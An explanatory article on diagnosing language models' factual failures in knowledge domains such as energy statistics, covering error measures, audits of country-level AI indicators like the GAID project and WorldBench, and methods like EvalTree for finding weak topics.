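# Explaining Why a Language Model Fails in Particular Knowledge Domains

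## What it means to explain a failure in a knowledge domain

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learn from large collections of text and answer questions in ordinary language. Their accuracy varies by subject. A model that names capital cities without error may give badly wrong figures for power stations. Evaluators therefore group questions by domain, meaning a subject area such as energy infrastructure, and compare the results. Explaining a failure in a domain means saying why the answers are wrong, not just reporting a low score. Researchers try to do this from the outside, by checking answers against published data, and from the inside, by examining the numbers a model computes while it answers.

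In *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, what share of South Sudan's population had access to electricity in 2016, offering ten options from 9% to 99%. The model chose 49% and attributed the figure to the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme. The answer key gives 9%. The researchers then asked the question again, this time preceded by three others and the model's own answers to them, one of which was wrong. The added questions concerned fossil fuels in the United States, agriculture in India and national investment in renewable energy, and nothing in the added text mentioned South Sudan. The model now chose 19% in all five runs and attributed that figure to the International Energy Agency.

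Both answers are confident fabrications, meaning specific but wrong answers given without any sign of doubt. In both settings the model gave its chosen option a probability of nearly 1, but this is weaker evidence of confidence than it appears, because the prompt required the model to write the percentage before the option's letter. Wang and colleagues measured the probability at the letter, when "49%" was already in the text. The agencies' names appear in the one sentence on method that the prompt also required.

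A model can be marked wrong on a numerical question for several reasons. It may never have learned the figure, or it may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. It may have given an outdated value or misread the question. The answer key may also be wrong, or list only one of several defensible values.

### How a model comes to state a number

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, rather than in a table with a row for, say, South Sudan. Qwen3-4B has about four billion parameters. During training, the model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. A fact affects the model only to the extent that sentences containing it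 have shifted the parameters. Parametric knowledge is whatever the model can state from its parameters alone, without a search engine or supplied documents.

When a user asks a question, its tokens pass through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation to get the following token.

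A language model always produces a next token, whether or not its training text contained the fact. After a question about a percentage, the likely continuation is some percentage. The model answers "I don't know" only where training has made those tokens probable.

### The competing explanations

A knowledge gap is a fact, or a body of facts, missing from a model's parametric knowledge. A wrong answer alone does not establish a gap. Suppose the 9% figure appeared in an encyclopedia article on South Sudan's economy. If the model cannot supply the figure even when given the article's text up to that point, the error is an encoding failure. If it completes the article correctly but still chooses 49% when asked, the error is a recall failure. An encoding failure calls for new training text or a supplied document, while asking in a different way may be enough to fix a recall failure.

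Wang and colleagues ran no such test, so their case leaves both possibilities open. The change from 49% to 19% shows that the model did not firmly associate either figure with the question. This is equally consistent with a model that guesses from a general impression and one that has stored the 9% figure but doesn't retrieve it with either prompt.

A model can also fail because the answer postdates its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain nothing. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, the sociologist Jason Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, for the 2025 values of eight AI-related quantities in 213 countries and territories. Meta had released the model in April 2024, so it could not have learned those values however well its training text covered the countries, and Hung lists the choice of year among the pilot's limitations. Outdated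 answers are a separate problem, in which the model gives a figure that was once right but has since been replaced, such as a country's power capacity before a large dam came into service. Neither problem looks likely for South Sudan in 2016, because Qwen3 dates from 2025, though statistical agencies do revise figures for past years.

Cutoffs are also less exact than they sound. In *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, a larger audit published in June, Hung (2026) had to estimate the cutoffs of two of his four models. He adds that training data contains little about the last months before any cutoff, because other sites have had little time to cite and copy new material.

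A misreading is easy to spot when the model's reply shows how it interpreted the question. One quantity in the February pilot was the "national hardware compute frontier", meaning the peak speed of the fastest AI computing cluster in a country. Llama-3 8B replied that "Afghanistan is a country, not a computing entity". An evaluator who counts that reply as ignorance of Afghan computing has mostly measured the effect of the question's wording. Misreadings are harder to catch when the model answers with a number, because a figure for the wrong year or a neighbouring country looks like an invented one until someone finds the place and year it belongs to.

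The remaining possible cause of a failure is the reference data, the values used to score the answers. These too can be wrong, outdated or a matter of judgement. *Towards international E-stat for monitoring the socio-economic activities across the globe* (2012) compares published totals for annual electricity generation in the United States. The US Energy Information Administration reported about 3,950 terawatt-hours (TWh), the United Nations 4,188 and the World Bank 4,165. The spread is about 6%, which can change whether an answer is marked correct. Hung's June audit accepts a number only if it lies within 10% of the reference value, so an answer of 3,700 TWh would pass against the Energy Information Administration's figure and fail against the other two, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

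The 9% figure for South Sudan needs the same scrutiny. An agency that counts solar lanterns as access would publish a different share from one that counts only grid connections. Still, definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 49%.

### Where a model fails, how, and why

Explaining a domain failure may mean any of three tasks, and people often report the result of one as the result of another.

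To locate a weak domain, an evaluator scores many answers, groups them by subject and compares error rates. A finding such as "this model gets energy questions wrong more often than trade questions" holds only for the questions asked and the reference data used.

Identifying the kind of failure requires examining the wrong answers. Hung's June audit sorts every answer into one of five categories: verified accuracy, confident fabrication, honest refusal, qualitative hedging (a description without a figure) and misattribution (an answer about another country, year or quantity). This is more useful than marking answers right or wrong, since a refusal does far less harm than an invented statistic. Yet the 49% would count as confident fabrication whether the correct figure was missing from the model's training text or the model failed to retrieve it. *PS-HalluBench* (2026), a test of ten models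 on 200 power-system questions, uses its own five failure categories. The models answered 39.35% correctly and did especially badly at verifying constraints, reasoning about network topology (which parts of a grid connect to which) and numerical analysis. These labels describe what the models failed to do, but not why. A model might fail a topology question because its training text contained few descriptions of grids, or because it fails to keep track of the connections described in the question.

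The cause of an error might be rare or contradictory training text, or a step in the computation that went wrong. For example, *Towards EnergyGPT (2025)* describes a version of Llama 3.1-8B with further training on energy texts. The model put world energy consumption in 2022 at roughly 5.6 trillion TWh, which is far too high. A comparison with the original Llama suggested that EnergyGPT inherited many of its main factual errors from that model, and that the extra training made some of them less frequent. This suggests that the energy texts were not the main source of the errors, but what went wrong in Llama's own training is still unknown.

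### The GAID project and its promise

The pairing of energy infrastructure with ethical governance comes from Hung's plan for his Global AI Dataset (GAID) project, published in January 2026. He began the dataset in late 2025 because figures on AI by country were scattered across many websites. He released the second version in January 2026 on Harvard Dataverse, a public repository. It covers 227 countries and territories from 1998 to 2025 in 20 domains, including talent, energy and ethics. The values come from 11 sources, including Stanford's AI Index, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the IEA's Energy and AI Observatory and UNESCO's observatory of AI ethics and governance.

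The basic unit is the indicator, one measured quantity for one place and time, such as a country's installed power capacity in 2022. If each quantity is counted only once across all places and years, the January plan gives a total of almost 26,000, while the June audit gives 24,453, in 259,546 rows of data. Hung calls the values ground truth, a stronger term than reference data.

He planned to spend the following twelve months on a public dashboard. Its first part would turn the dataset into national profiles, with maps and charts. Its second would send questions automatically to models such as GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, ask them to estimate the state of AI safety, fairness and readiness in particular regions, and compare the estimates with GAID values. The plan also foresees composite indices, which are scores made by weighting and combining several indicators. The one error measure it names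 is the mean absolute error. For n questions, with m the model's answer and r the reference value, this is

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |m − r|

that is, the average distance between answer and reference, regardless of direction. Hung intended to compare such errors across four tiers of national income, to see whether they grow as countries get poorer.

One stated aim of the dashboard is to explain why a model fails by "locating specific knowledge gaps in areas such as energy infrastructure or ethical governance". This combines the tasks just separated. The South Sudan answer of 49% contributes an absolute error of 40 percentage points and the answer of 19% contributes an error of 10, whichever explanation on the list is correct. A large average error shows that a domain is weak, but calling the weakness a knowledge gap assumes that the model lacks the facts, which the error measure cannot show.

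The two areas are still useful to compare because a correct answer is hard to define in each for a different reason. Electricity generation is a physical quantity, and when agencies disagree about it, they can usually trace the difference to definitions and methods. A national score for ethical AI governance depends on which components an institution chooses and how it weights them. Two careful institutions can score the same country differently without either making a measurement error, so a model that misses one institution's score may be close to the other's.

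Hung's own tests have so far covered energy infrastructure and ethics only lightly. None of the 18 indicators in the June audit measures energy infrastructure. A candidate indicator for the power capacity of national AI computing clusters was dropped because, in the 2022 data, it ranked countries exactly as their total training compute did. GAID had no dedicated ethics measures for 2010 to 2022, so the audit used two questions from a 2023 opinion survey in about 35 countries, on whether AI products bring more benefits than drawbacks and whether they make people nervous. Both measure public attitudes rather than how a state governs AI.

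### Two senses of interpretability

Hung describes the dashboard as an interpretability tool, using "interpretability" to mean making errors visible. The February pilot describes language models' lack of a mechanism for checking whether their outputs are factually grounded as an "interpretability gap". A map of errors by country, or a chart of errors by domain, fills this gap. Such a breakdown shows where a model fails and can also narrow the list of causes. If errors are low for years before the training cutoff and jump for years after it, missing training data for the later years is the likely cause.

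In machine learning research the word more often means the study of a model's internals, and this is the sense in which interpretability might say why an answer came out wrong. Three tools recur:

- A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, for instance whether the country in a question has a high or a low rate of access to electricity.
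- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, each ideally matching one concept, such as "South Sudan" or "percentage".
- Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another, to see which of them change the answer. If activations from a question about Kenya, inserted into the question about South Sudan, bring Kenya's figure with them, the patched layer has a part in supplying the number.

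This kind of evidence could help distinguish a recall failure from a knowledge gap, which the error tables do not do. If a probe could read a value close to 9% from Qwen3-4B's activations while the model wrote 49%, a recall failure would become more plausible. The result would not be conclusive, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses in its answer.

The two senses also require different access to the model. An evaluator can build an error breakdown from text alone, which is what the public interfaces to GPT-5, Gemini and Claude return. Probing and patching require the model's activations, which outside researchers can normally obtain only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. All four models in Hung's June audit are open-weight, but he queried them through hosted interfaces and classified the text of their answers.

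## Measuring how far answers are from the reference data

To audit a model's factual knowledge, an evaluator turns published values into questions, sends them to the model and scores the replies. The evaluator has to choose indicators, word the questions, decide what counts as an answer, pick an error measure and then separate the effects of country, subject and model. Each decision can change the result, and sometimes reverse it. In Hung's June 2026 audit, four models were more accurate about poorer countries than about richer ones, while other audits of country statistics have found the opposite.

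### Choosing indicators and wording questions

Hung kept only GAID indicators with reference values for at least ten countries in at least one of six years between 2010 and 2023. He grouped them into eight themes, such as safety, regulation and adoption, and dropped any indicator that ranked countries almost exactly as another did. This left 18 indicators and about 2,990 observations, each for one country, indicator and year.

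The number of countries with data varies widely by indicator. The World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index, which rates digital government, covers 198 countries, while the share of women among new computer science doctorates is available for only 16. Figures on security breaches in businesses exist for about 36 countries, mostly in Europe. A European country's score therefore depends partly on questions that are not asked about most African countries.

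Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, avoided most of this problem by using 11 World Bank indicators, such as population and unemployment, each with data for about 200 countries. They asked 20 models released in 2023 the same 2,225 questions. Their standard question named no year, and they used the average over the past three years as the reference value because many countries lack data for any particular year. They found that other ways of choosing the reference value changed it only slightly. The average could still mislead when a quantity changes suddenly. If a country has 1,000 MW of power capacity for two years and a new dam raises it to 2,200 MW in the third, the average is 1,400 MW, so a model that gives the current figure is scored as 800 MW off.

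Hung named a data source and a year in each question and asked for a specific number if the model had one. He also wrote a comparative version, which asked how the country performed relative to its regional average, and a contextual version, which put the question inside a short description of a governance analysis. All models ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick the most probable token. This should make replies repeatable, but when Hung asked a random 5% of the questions twice, the two results agreed only 90.1% of the time. Agreement ranged from 83.8% for DeepSeek-V3 to 94.9% for Mistral Large 3.

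### Turning replies into data

A model asked for a number may reply with a sentence, several numbers or a refusal. Moayeri and colleagues instructed the models to give only the number and included one worked example, about Switzerland. A program then extracted a number from each reply, usually the first, and handled endings such as "million". It obtained a number in 88.9% of cases. The researchers checked 945 of these by hand and found that the program had read 98.7% correctly. It had read only 93.7% correctly among 825 replies with very large errors, so the program rather than the model caused some of the worst apparent mistakes. Hung also sorted replies automatically and describes a hand check of a random 5%, but he gives no error rate for his classifier.

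Hung's scheme counts every confident number more than 10% from the reference value as a confident fabrication. This groups near misses and figures from the wrong year with guesses that are off by a factor of a thousand. *norregel* (2026), a test on dated numeric values in Norwegian law, sorts answers into correct, outdated, wrong and uninterpretable. It also splits the wrong answers into values that the law adopted later and values that appear nowhere in its history. GAID contains values for many years, so an evaluator could run a similar check on the June replies. If a model's figure for 2019 is wrong but matches the 2016 value exactly, the model has probably learned something about that country.

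The evaluator must also decide how to handle replies that contain no number. Moayeri and colleagues excluded them, so a model that declined the hardest questions would look better than one that guessed. But counting refusals as errors treats "I don't know" as no better than an invented statistic. The simplest remedy is to publish the error together with the share of questions the model answered.

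### Four error measures and one set of answers

Evaluators mostly use one of four measures, in which m is again the model's answer and r the reference value:

- Mean absolute error: (1/n) × Σ |m − r|, in the units of the indicator.
- Relative error: |m − r| / r, the distance as a share of the reference value.
- A tolerance band: the answer counts as correct if |m − r| ≤ t × r, where t is the tolerance. Hung set t at 0.1.
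- Rank correlation: ρ = Cov(R(m), R(r)) / (σ<sub>R(m)</sub> × σ<sub>R(r)</sub>), where R replaces each value by its rank, Cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. This is Spearman's ρ. It is 1 if the answers put the countries in the right order and −1 if they reverse it.

An invented example shows how far these can diverge. A model gives the installed power capacity of three countries:

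| Country | True capacity (MW) | Answer (MW) | Absolute error (MW) | Relative error | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 540 | 40 | 8% | Yes |
| B | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% | No |
| C | 50,000 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 4% | Yes |

The mean absolute error is 1,013 MW, about twice country A's capacity, and the mean relative error is 10.7%. Two of the three answers fall within the band. All three are in the correct order, so the rank correlation ρ is 1. Someone might reject the model based on the mean absolute error alone, but would find nothing wrong with it based on the rank correlation alone.

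About two thirds of the total absolute error comes from country C, where the model's relative error was smallest. The same problem would affect Hung's planned dashboard, which was to compare absolute errors across income groups. For quantities that grow with the size of an economy, poor countries would tend to show small errors simply because their values are small. An evaluator also cannot average absolute errors measured in megawatts with those measured in percentages.

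Mean absolute error works better when every answer is on the same scale. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) used it to compare models' predictions with opinion data from many countries. Errors were smaller where income per head and internet use were higher. Depending on the model, differences in income accounted for only 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries.

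Relative error makes large and small countries comparable, but it behaves badly near zero and has no value at all when r is zero. Moayeri and colleagues divided by whichever was larger, the answer or the reference value:

error = |m − r| / max(m, r)

For positive reference values, the result lies between 0 and 1. An answer of half the true value and an answer of twice the true value both get 0.5, whereas ordinary relative error gives 50% and 100%. If the true value is zero, any positive answer gets the maximum error of 1, even if the answer is one patent and the true number is zero.

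Percentages are also difficult to score with this formula, because answers that are off by the same number of points can get very different errors. For access to electricity in South Sudan, an answer of 19% when the reference figure is 9% gets an error of 0.53. For another country, an answer of 80% when the reference figure is 90% is also ten points off but gets an error of only 0.11. Whether the two mistakes are equally serious depends on what the user needs the figure for.

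A tolerance band gives the most readable result, a share of correct answers, but the evaluator has to choose its width. *AfriEconQA* (2026), which tests systems on questions about World Bank economic reports, lists several near misses. One system put Somalia's inflation in 2024 at 5.5% when the key had 5.6%, and Ghana's projected poverty rate at 53.8% instead of 53.3%. Both answers pass a 10% band and fail an exact match, though the errors are weak evidence about parametric knowledge because these systems could consult documents. A band also ignores the size of a miss, so for country B, answers of 4,000 MW and 4 million MW both count as wrong.

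Comparing ranks suits questions where the model's scale has no fixed meaning. Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, gave models the coordinates and surroundings of places around the world and asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density and rainfall. Nothing defined how much rainfall a 5.1 stood for, so they compared only the order of the ratings. The best rank correlations ranged from 0.78 for built-up area to 0.89 for average temperature. The same models still overestimated some regions and underestimated others in similar ways. A high rank correlation cannot rule out these regional errors or errors of scale. If the model in the example had multiplied all three capacities by ten, ρ would still be 1.

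Manvi and colleagues also asked for ratings with no correct answer, such as how attractive or moral a place's residents are. Models tended to give lower ratings to places with high infant mortality. The researchers' bias score multiplies three quantities: the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, the average deviation of the ratings from their own mean, and the square of the answer rate. A model that refuses half of these questions therefore gets a quarter of the bias score it would get by answering them all, if the other two quantities stay the same. Rewarding refusals makes sense for insulting questions, but in an audit of power statistics the same rule would give a better score to a model that refused to provide them.

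### Separating the country from the question

A low accuracy for one region may come from the region or from the questions that happen to concern it. To separate the two, Hung used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which estimates the probability P that a reply is a confident fabrication:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β<sub>region</sub> + β<sub>model</sub> + β<sub>year</sub> + β<sub>theme</sub> + u<sub>country</sub>

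The left side is the logarithm of the odds of fabrication, which are the chance of fabrication divided by the chance of any other reply. The β terms raise or lower the odds for each region, model, year and theme, and u gives each country its own baseline. Hung reports the results as odds ratios. A ratio of 0.5 for a region means that the odds of fabrication there are half those in the comparison region, with the other listed factors held constant. The equation has a term for each theme but not for each indicator.

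Even without a regression, separate figures for each region are better than one overall score. *ListQA* (2026), a test that asks models for lists of facts drawn from Wikipedia, found the weakest results for Africa and Asia. But 78% of its regional sample concerns North America, so the overall score barely reflects those results.

### The February pilot

In the February pilot, Hung put 1,704 questions to Llama-3 8B, one for each combination of quantity and country. Of the replies, 11.4% contained a number or other specific fact, and 44.0% were some form of "I don't know." Another 0.7% were misunderstandings or corrections of the question, and the remaining 43.8% discussed the topic in general terms or suggested where to look.

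Hung never compared the 11.4% of replies with GAID. He calls them "factual" and their share the "knowledge rate", but these labels describe only the form of the reply. The 2025 values are from after the model's training, so any figure it gave was at best a forecast or an older value, and admitting ignorance was the better reply. A high "knowledge rate" in this pilot may therefore indicate a greater tendency to guess.

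The country rankings are based on very little data, since each country got eight questions and one reply changes its rate by 12.5 percentage points. Angola is among both the 30 countries with the most refusals and the 20 with the most numerical replies. Most of the 30 countries with the most refusals are in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, which fits Hung's view that the model is less informed about poorer countries. It could also mean that the model guesses more readily about countries that appear often in its training text. The pilot measured how often a small model gives a number, and the accuracy of those numbers remains unknown.

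### The June audit

For the June audit, Hung compared the replies with GAID values and asked only about years that he judged to fall within the models' training data. Besides DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large 3, he tested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. With three versions of each question, the four models produced 35,880 replies. Of these, 27.4% were within 10% of the reference value and 71.8% were confident fabrications. The question asked for a number only if the information was available, but under 0.1% of replies were refusals, so a user would have had almost no warning about which figures to distrust.

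The share of fabricated replies across the four models ranged from 61.2% for Mistral Large 3 to 85.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. The subject made an even larger difference than the model. Accuracy averaged 42.2% on the regulation theme and 1.8% on the theme Hung calls safety, which covers the computing power used to train a country's AI models and the number of parameters they have. Llama 4 Maverick answered none of its 342 safety questions correctly, and Qwen3 answered one.

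The 1.8% partly reflects the scoring, because a 10% band is very narrow for training compute, which varies by many powers of ten between countries and years. A model that got the power of ten right and guessed uniformly on a logarithmic scale within it would land in the band about 9% of the time. The models did worse than that, so they probably often missed the order of magnitude too, or used different units. The reference values also depend on which AI systems the research organisation Epoch AI had catalogued for each country, so a model could give the correct compute for every famous system and still miss the national total.

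Conversely, the regulation score may overstate what the models know. One of its two indicators is whether a country has published a national AI strategy, which is either yes or no. The other is the number of AI-related bills enacted in 2023, which is probably zero for many countries. An evaluator could compare the models with a program that always gives the most common value. Without that baseline, a score of 42.2% does not show that the models know AI law well.

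Wording had a smaller effect. The direct question produced 75.9% confident fabrications, the contextual version 72.4% and the comparative version 67.0%. Accuracy rose from 23.5% with the direct question to 31.7% with the comparative one, so the models were not simply hedging more. In the regression, the odds of fabrication with the comparative version were 0.59 times those with the direct version. Hung concludes that asking for comparisons may help users get fewer wrong figures. The improvement may instead arise because models answer a comparative question with figures for both the country and the region, which gives the classifier more chances to find a match. Hung does not say which number the classifier reads. Rescoring only the country's figure in each reply would show which explanation is right.

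### Why accuracy came out higher for the Global South

The Global South is a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and the Global North is a loose term for the world's richer countries. Hung expected more fabrication about the South but found less. Mistral Large 3 was 44.5% accurate for the South and 29.7% for the North, and the other three models showed the same pattern. By region, accuracy was highest for Africa at 35.1%, compared with 24.4% for Europe.

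One of Hung's two explanations is that a proportional band favours small values, which are more common in poorer countries. In his example, a model's answer of 40 AI publications for a poor country passes when the true number is 44, but its answer of 12,000 for the United States fails when the true number is 15,000.

The following checks use only the band definition and counts from Hung's paper, but do not appear in it. The two answers in his example differ in relative error as well as scale, since 40 is 9% too low and 12,000 is 20% too low. An answer for the United States that was also 9% too low would be about 13,600, and it would pass. Whether an answer passes depends only on the ratio m / r, which must lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so multiplying both numbers by a thousand does not change the result.

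The band is stricter for small counts because publications are counted in whole numbers. If the true count is 15,000, any of 3,001 whole numbers passes. If it is 44, only the nine numbers from 40 to 48 pass. If it is from 1 to 9, only the exact number passes.

Small counts may still be easier to guess, because there are fewer plausible answers. A model that knows only that a country publishes between zero and five AI papers a year has a one-in-six chance of picking the right number at random. If it knows only that a country publishes between 1,000 and 100,000, and guesses on a logarithmic scale, its chance of landing in the band is about 4%. Zero is the extreme case, since a model that answers "0" for every small country may often be right without knowing anything about them. This would give Hung's explanation some support, though for a different reason from the one he gives. Scoring the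 observations separately for reference values of zero, one to nine, and ten or more would be an easy test.

The yes-or-no question on national strategies cannot account for much of the gap. It covers 35 countries in two years, so it contributes at most 70 of the 2,990 observations. Even if all 70 concerned the Global South and every answer was right, removing them would lower the South's accuracy by only about three percentage points.

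Hung's other explanation for the gap between North and South is the mix of indicators. Almost all values for training compute and parameters belong to a few rich countries, and models fail these questions most often. His figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. Averaged over the four models, accuracy was about 21.4% for the North and 32.1% for the South. Overall accuracy was 27.4%, so about 1,300 of the observations must concern the North. If all 114 observations in the safety theme concerned the North, removing them would raise its accuracy to about 23.2% and shrink the gap from 10.7 points to 8.8. The safety questions therefore account for less than a fifth of the gap.

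In the regression, which held model, year and theme constant, the odds of fabrication were also lower for Africa, at 0.52 times those for Europe (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.71). But indicators differ within themes. The adoption theme combines the GovTech index, which covers nearly every country, with the share of businesses that analyse big data, which covers 34. If the GovTech index is easier to answer, African countries have an advantage that controlling for theme does not remove. A regression with a separate term for each indicator would remove it.

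The most likely explanations are therefore small values that can be guessed and the mix of indicators within themes, but Hung's published totals are not enough to confirm either. He concludes only that the result may reflect which values GAID contains rather than better knowledge of poorer countries.

### Audits that found the opposite

*WorldBench* is less exposed to these problems because almost every country gets the same questions. Across 20 models and 11 indicators, Moayeri and colleagues found a mean error of 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for sub-Saharan Africa. The error rose from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones, and low-income countries had the highest error in 90% of the models. They also sorted countries into random groups to see how large a gap chance alone would produce, and the real gaps were almost always much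 larger.

The error measure may contribute to the gap between rich and poor countries. Almost everyone in rich countries has electricity, so a model that always answers 100% gets an error near zero there, while poor countries have lower and more varied rates. For carbon dioxide emissions per head, poor countries' values are often close to zero, where small absolute mistakes produce large relative errors. But the share of renewable energy, which is often high in poor countries because households burn wood, was also among the indicators with the largest gaps, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

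Moayeri and colleagues tested a Cohere model with and without web search. Search reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. With search, the model could answer about poor countries nearly as well as about rich ones, which helps to rule out another explanation, that statistics on poor countries are too unreliable to match. Merely naming a source did not help, as the mean error was 0.465 in 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank.

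The models in *WorldBench* are now old, but newer ones show a similar gap. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions on population and health statistics, each asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. Across eight models, accuracy in English was 20% for Nigeria and 49–50% for the other two countries. The three strongest models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, scored between 66% and 79% on the British and American questions, while no model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian ones in any language.

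On the Nigerian questions, average accuracy was 9 points lower in Yorùbá, the weakest of the five languages, than in English. This gap was smaller than the 30 points between Nigeria and the other countries in English. Asking for answers in English while keeping the questions in the Nigerian languages changed accuracy by less than two points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the facts, but wrong answers alone cannot establish this.

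They had Claude Opus 5 judge the answers instead of using a fixed band, and told it to accept numbers that were the same or very close, such as 89% for 88.9%. This is much stricter than Hung's 10% band, so the 20% for Nigeria and his 35.1% for Africa are not comparable. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the eight models tested, and the researchers left a check by human annotators to future work. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from a single survey report, so a model that had learned that report well would have looked much better informed about the country. These flaws make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to have produced a 30-point gap.

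*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models on claims rather than statistics and found the same pattern. Every model was more accurate at fact-checking statements from the Global North than those from the Global South. Together, these results make it unlikely that models have learned more about poorer countries, even though Hung's June figures, read literally, suggest this.

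The country is only part of the explanation. Afolabi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5 in English on all 54 African countries, and it correctly answered 26.0% of the statistics questions, 95.8% of the culture questions and 97.7% of the politics questions. The culture and politics questions ask about well-known facts such as capitals, leaders and landmarks, where the answer is usually a name, while a statistical answer has to match a number almost exactly. The gap between subjects therefore reflects both what the model knows and the kind of answer each subject requires.

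## Finding the domains where a model is weak

The audits so far started from subjects that researchers had chosen, such as population statistics or AI regulation. This approach misses weaknesses outside those subjects and can miss narrow ones inside them. A model might answer most energy questions correctly and still fail on those about power grids.

To look for weaknesses that nobody suspected, evaluators can sort the questions in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) into topics, search a large collection of text for facts the model gets wrong, or group questions by features in the model's activations. Each method produces a list of suspect topics, some of which will be false alarms.

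### Fixed topic labels

The simplest method compares accuracy across topics that a benchmark's designers have labelled in advance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. The last domain is so broad that a weakness in energy infrastructure could easily go unnoticed in its average.

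GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated filter removed ambiguous ones and those that leading models found too easy. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. The prompt tells the model to admit that it doesn't know rather than give a wrong answer, and the main score rewards this:

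score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Here c, p and i are the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, and a is the number of questions the model declined to answer. A model scores 0 if it declines every question or gets half right and half wrong.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a score of only 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon gave an incorrect answer to only 11% of the questions it failed to get right, which, together with its score, implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. Which model is weaker depends on whether a missing answer or a wrong one does more harm, and the same is true when comparing domains.

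Artificial Analysis charts its results by domain, with the best model in each domain in green and the worst in red. Because the colours compare models within a domain, they help a law firm choose a model but do not show whether a particular model is worse at law than at health. The same is true of the rankings that Jackson and colleagues reported in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A smaller model, Grok 4 Fast, came seventh in science but sixteenth overall. These models are now old, but the results show that a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to its rank in a single domain.

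### Trees built from the questions

With fixed labels, someone has to decide beforehand how finely to divide the subject. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, instead derive the divisions from the questions. Their method needs a benchmark with reference answers, a record of which questions the model got right, and an accuracy threshold τ below which a topic counts as weak. It then works as follows:

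1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires in a short phrase.
2. An embedding model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar phrases get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the questions into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them best. It then divides each group in the same way, which produces a tree with single questions at the ends.
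4. The language model writes a description of each branch by summarising the descriptions below it.
5. A program tests whether the accuracy on each branch is significantly below τ.

The output is a list of descriptions of weak branches. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% accurate at analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

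The test in step 5 asks how likely a result this bad would be if the model's true accuracy were τ. For k correct answers out of n, this probability is

P(X ≤ k) = Σ<sub>j=0…k</sub> C(n, j) × τ<sup>j</sup> × (1 − τ)<sup>n−j</sup>

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of n. By default, a branch counts as weak if the probability is below 0.05. With τ at 0.7, a branch of 20 questions counts as weak if the model gets at most 10 right. A branch of five, the smallest that EvalTree considers, counts only if the model gets at most one right, so the method will miss many small weak topics.

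To keep the list from being too general, EvalTree reports a weak branch only if every sub-branch with at least 20 questions is also weak. Suppose a model gets 55 of 100 energy questions right: 40 of 50 on fuels and 15 of 50 on power grids. Its accuracy is significantly below 70% on energy as a whole but not on fuels, so EvalTree goes one level down and reports only power grids.

To check the method, Zeng and colleagues simulated results for a hypothetical model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree recovered these weaknesses better than two earlier methods for most lengths of the list of reported weaknesses. They also generated extra training problems for Llama 3.1 8B. Problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree found raised the model's accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as problems aimed at mathematics in general. This is good evidence that the reported branches were real weaknesses, at least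 in mathematics, where practice on similar problems helps. Practice on similar facts may not help in the same way, because a model cannot work out Ghana's power capacity from Kenya's.

The method can also miss weaknesses in factual knowledge. For general-knowledge questions, the prompt in step 1 tells the language model to leave out the question's context and specifics. A question about Kenya's power capacity and one about Brazil's patents could therefore both become "recalling a national statistic", and the evaluator would not see a weakness in energy. An evaluator looking for weak knowledge domains should change the prompt so that the phrase names the subject.

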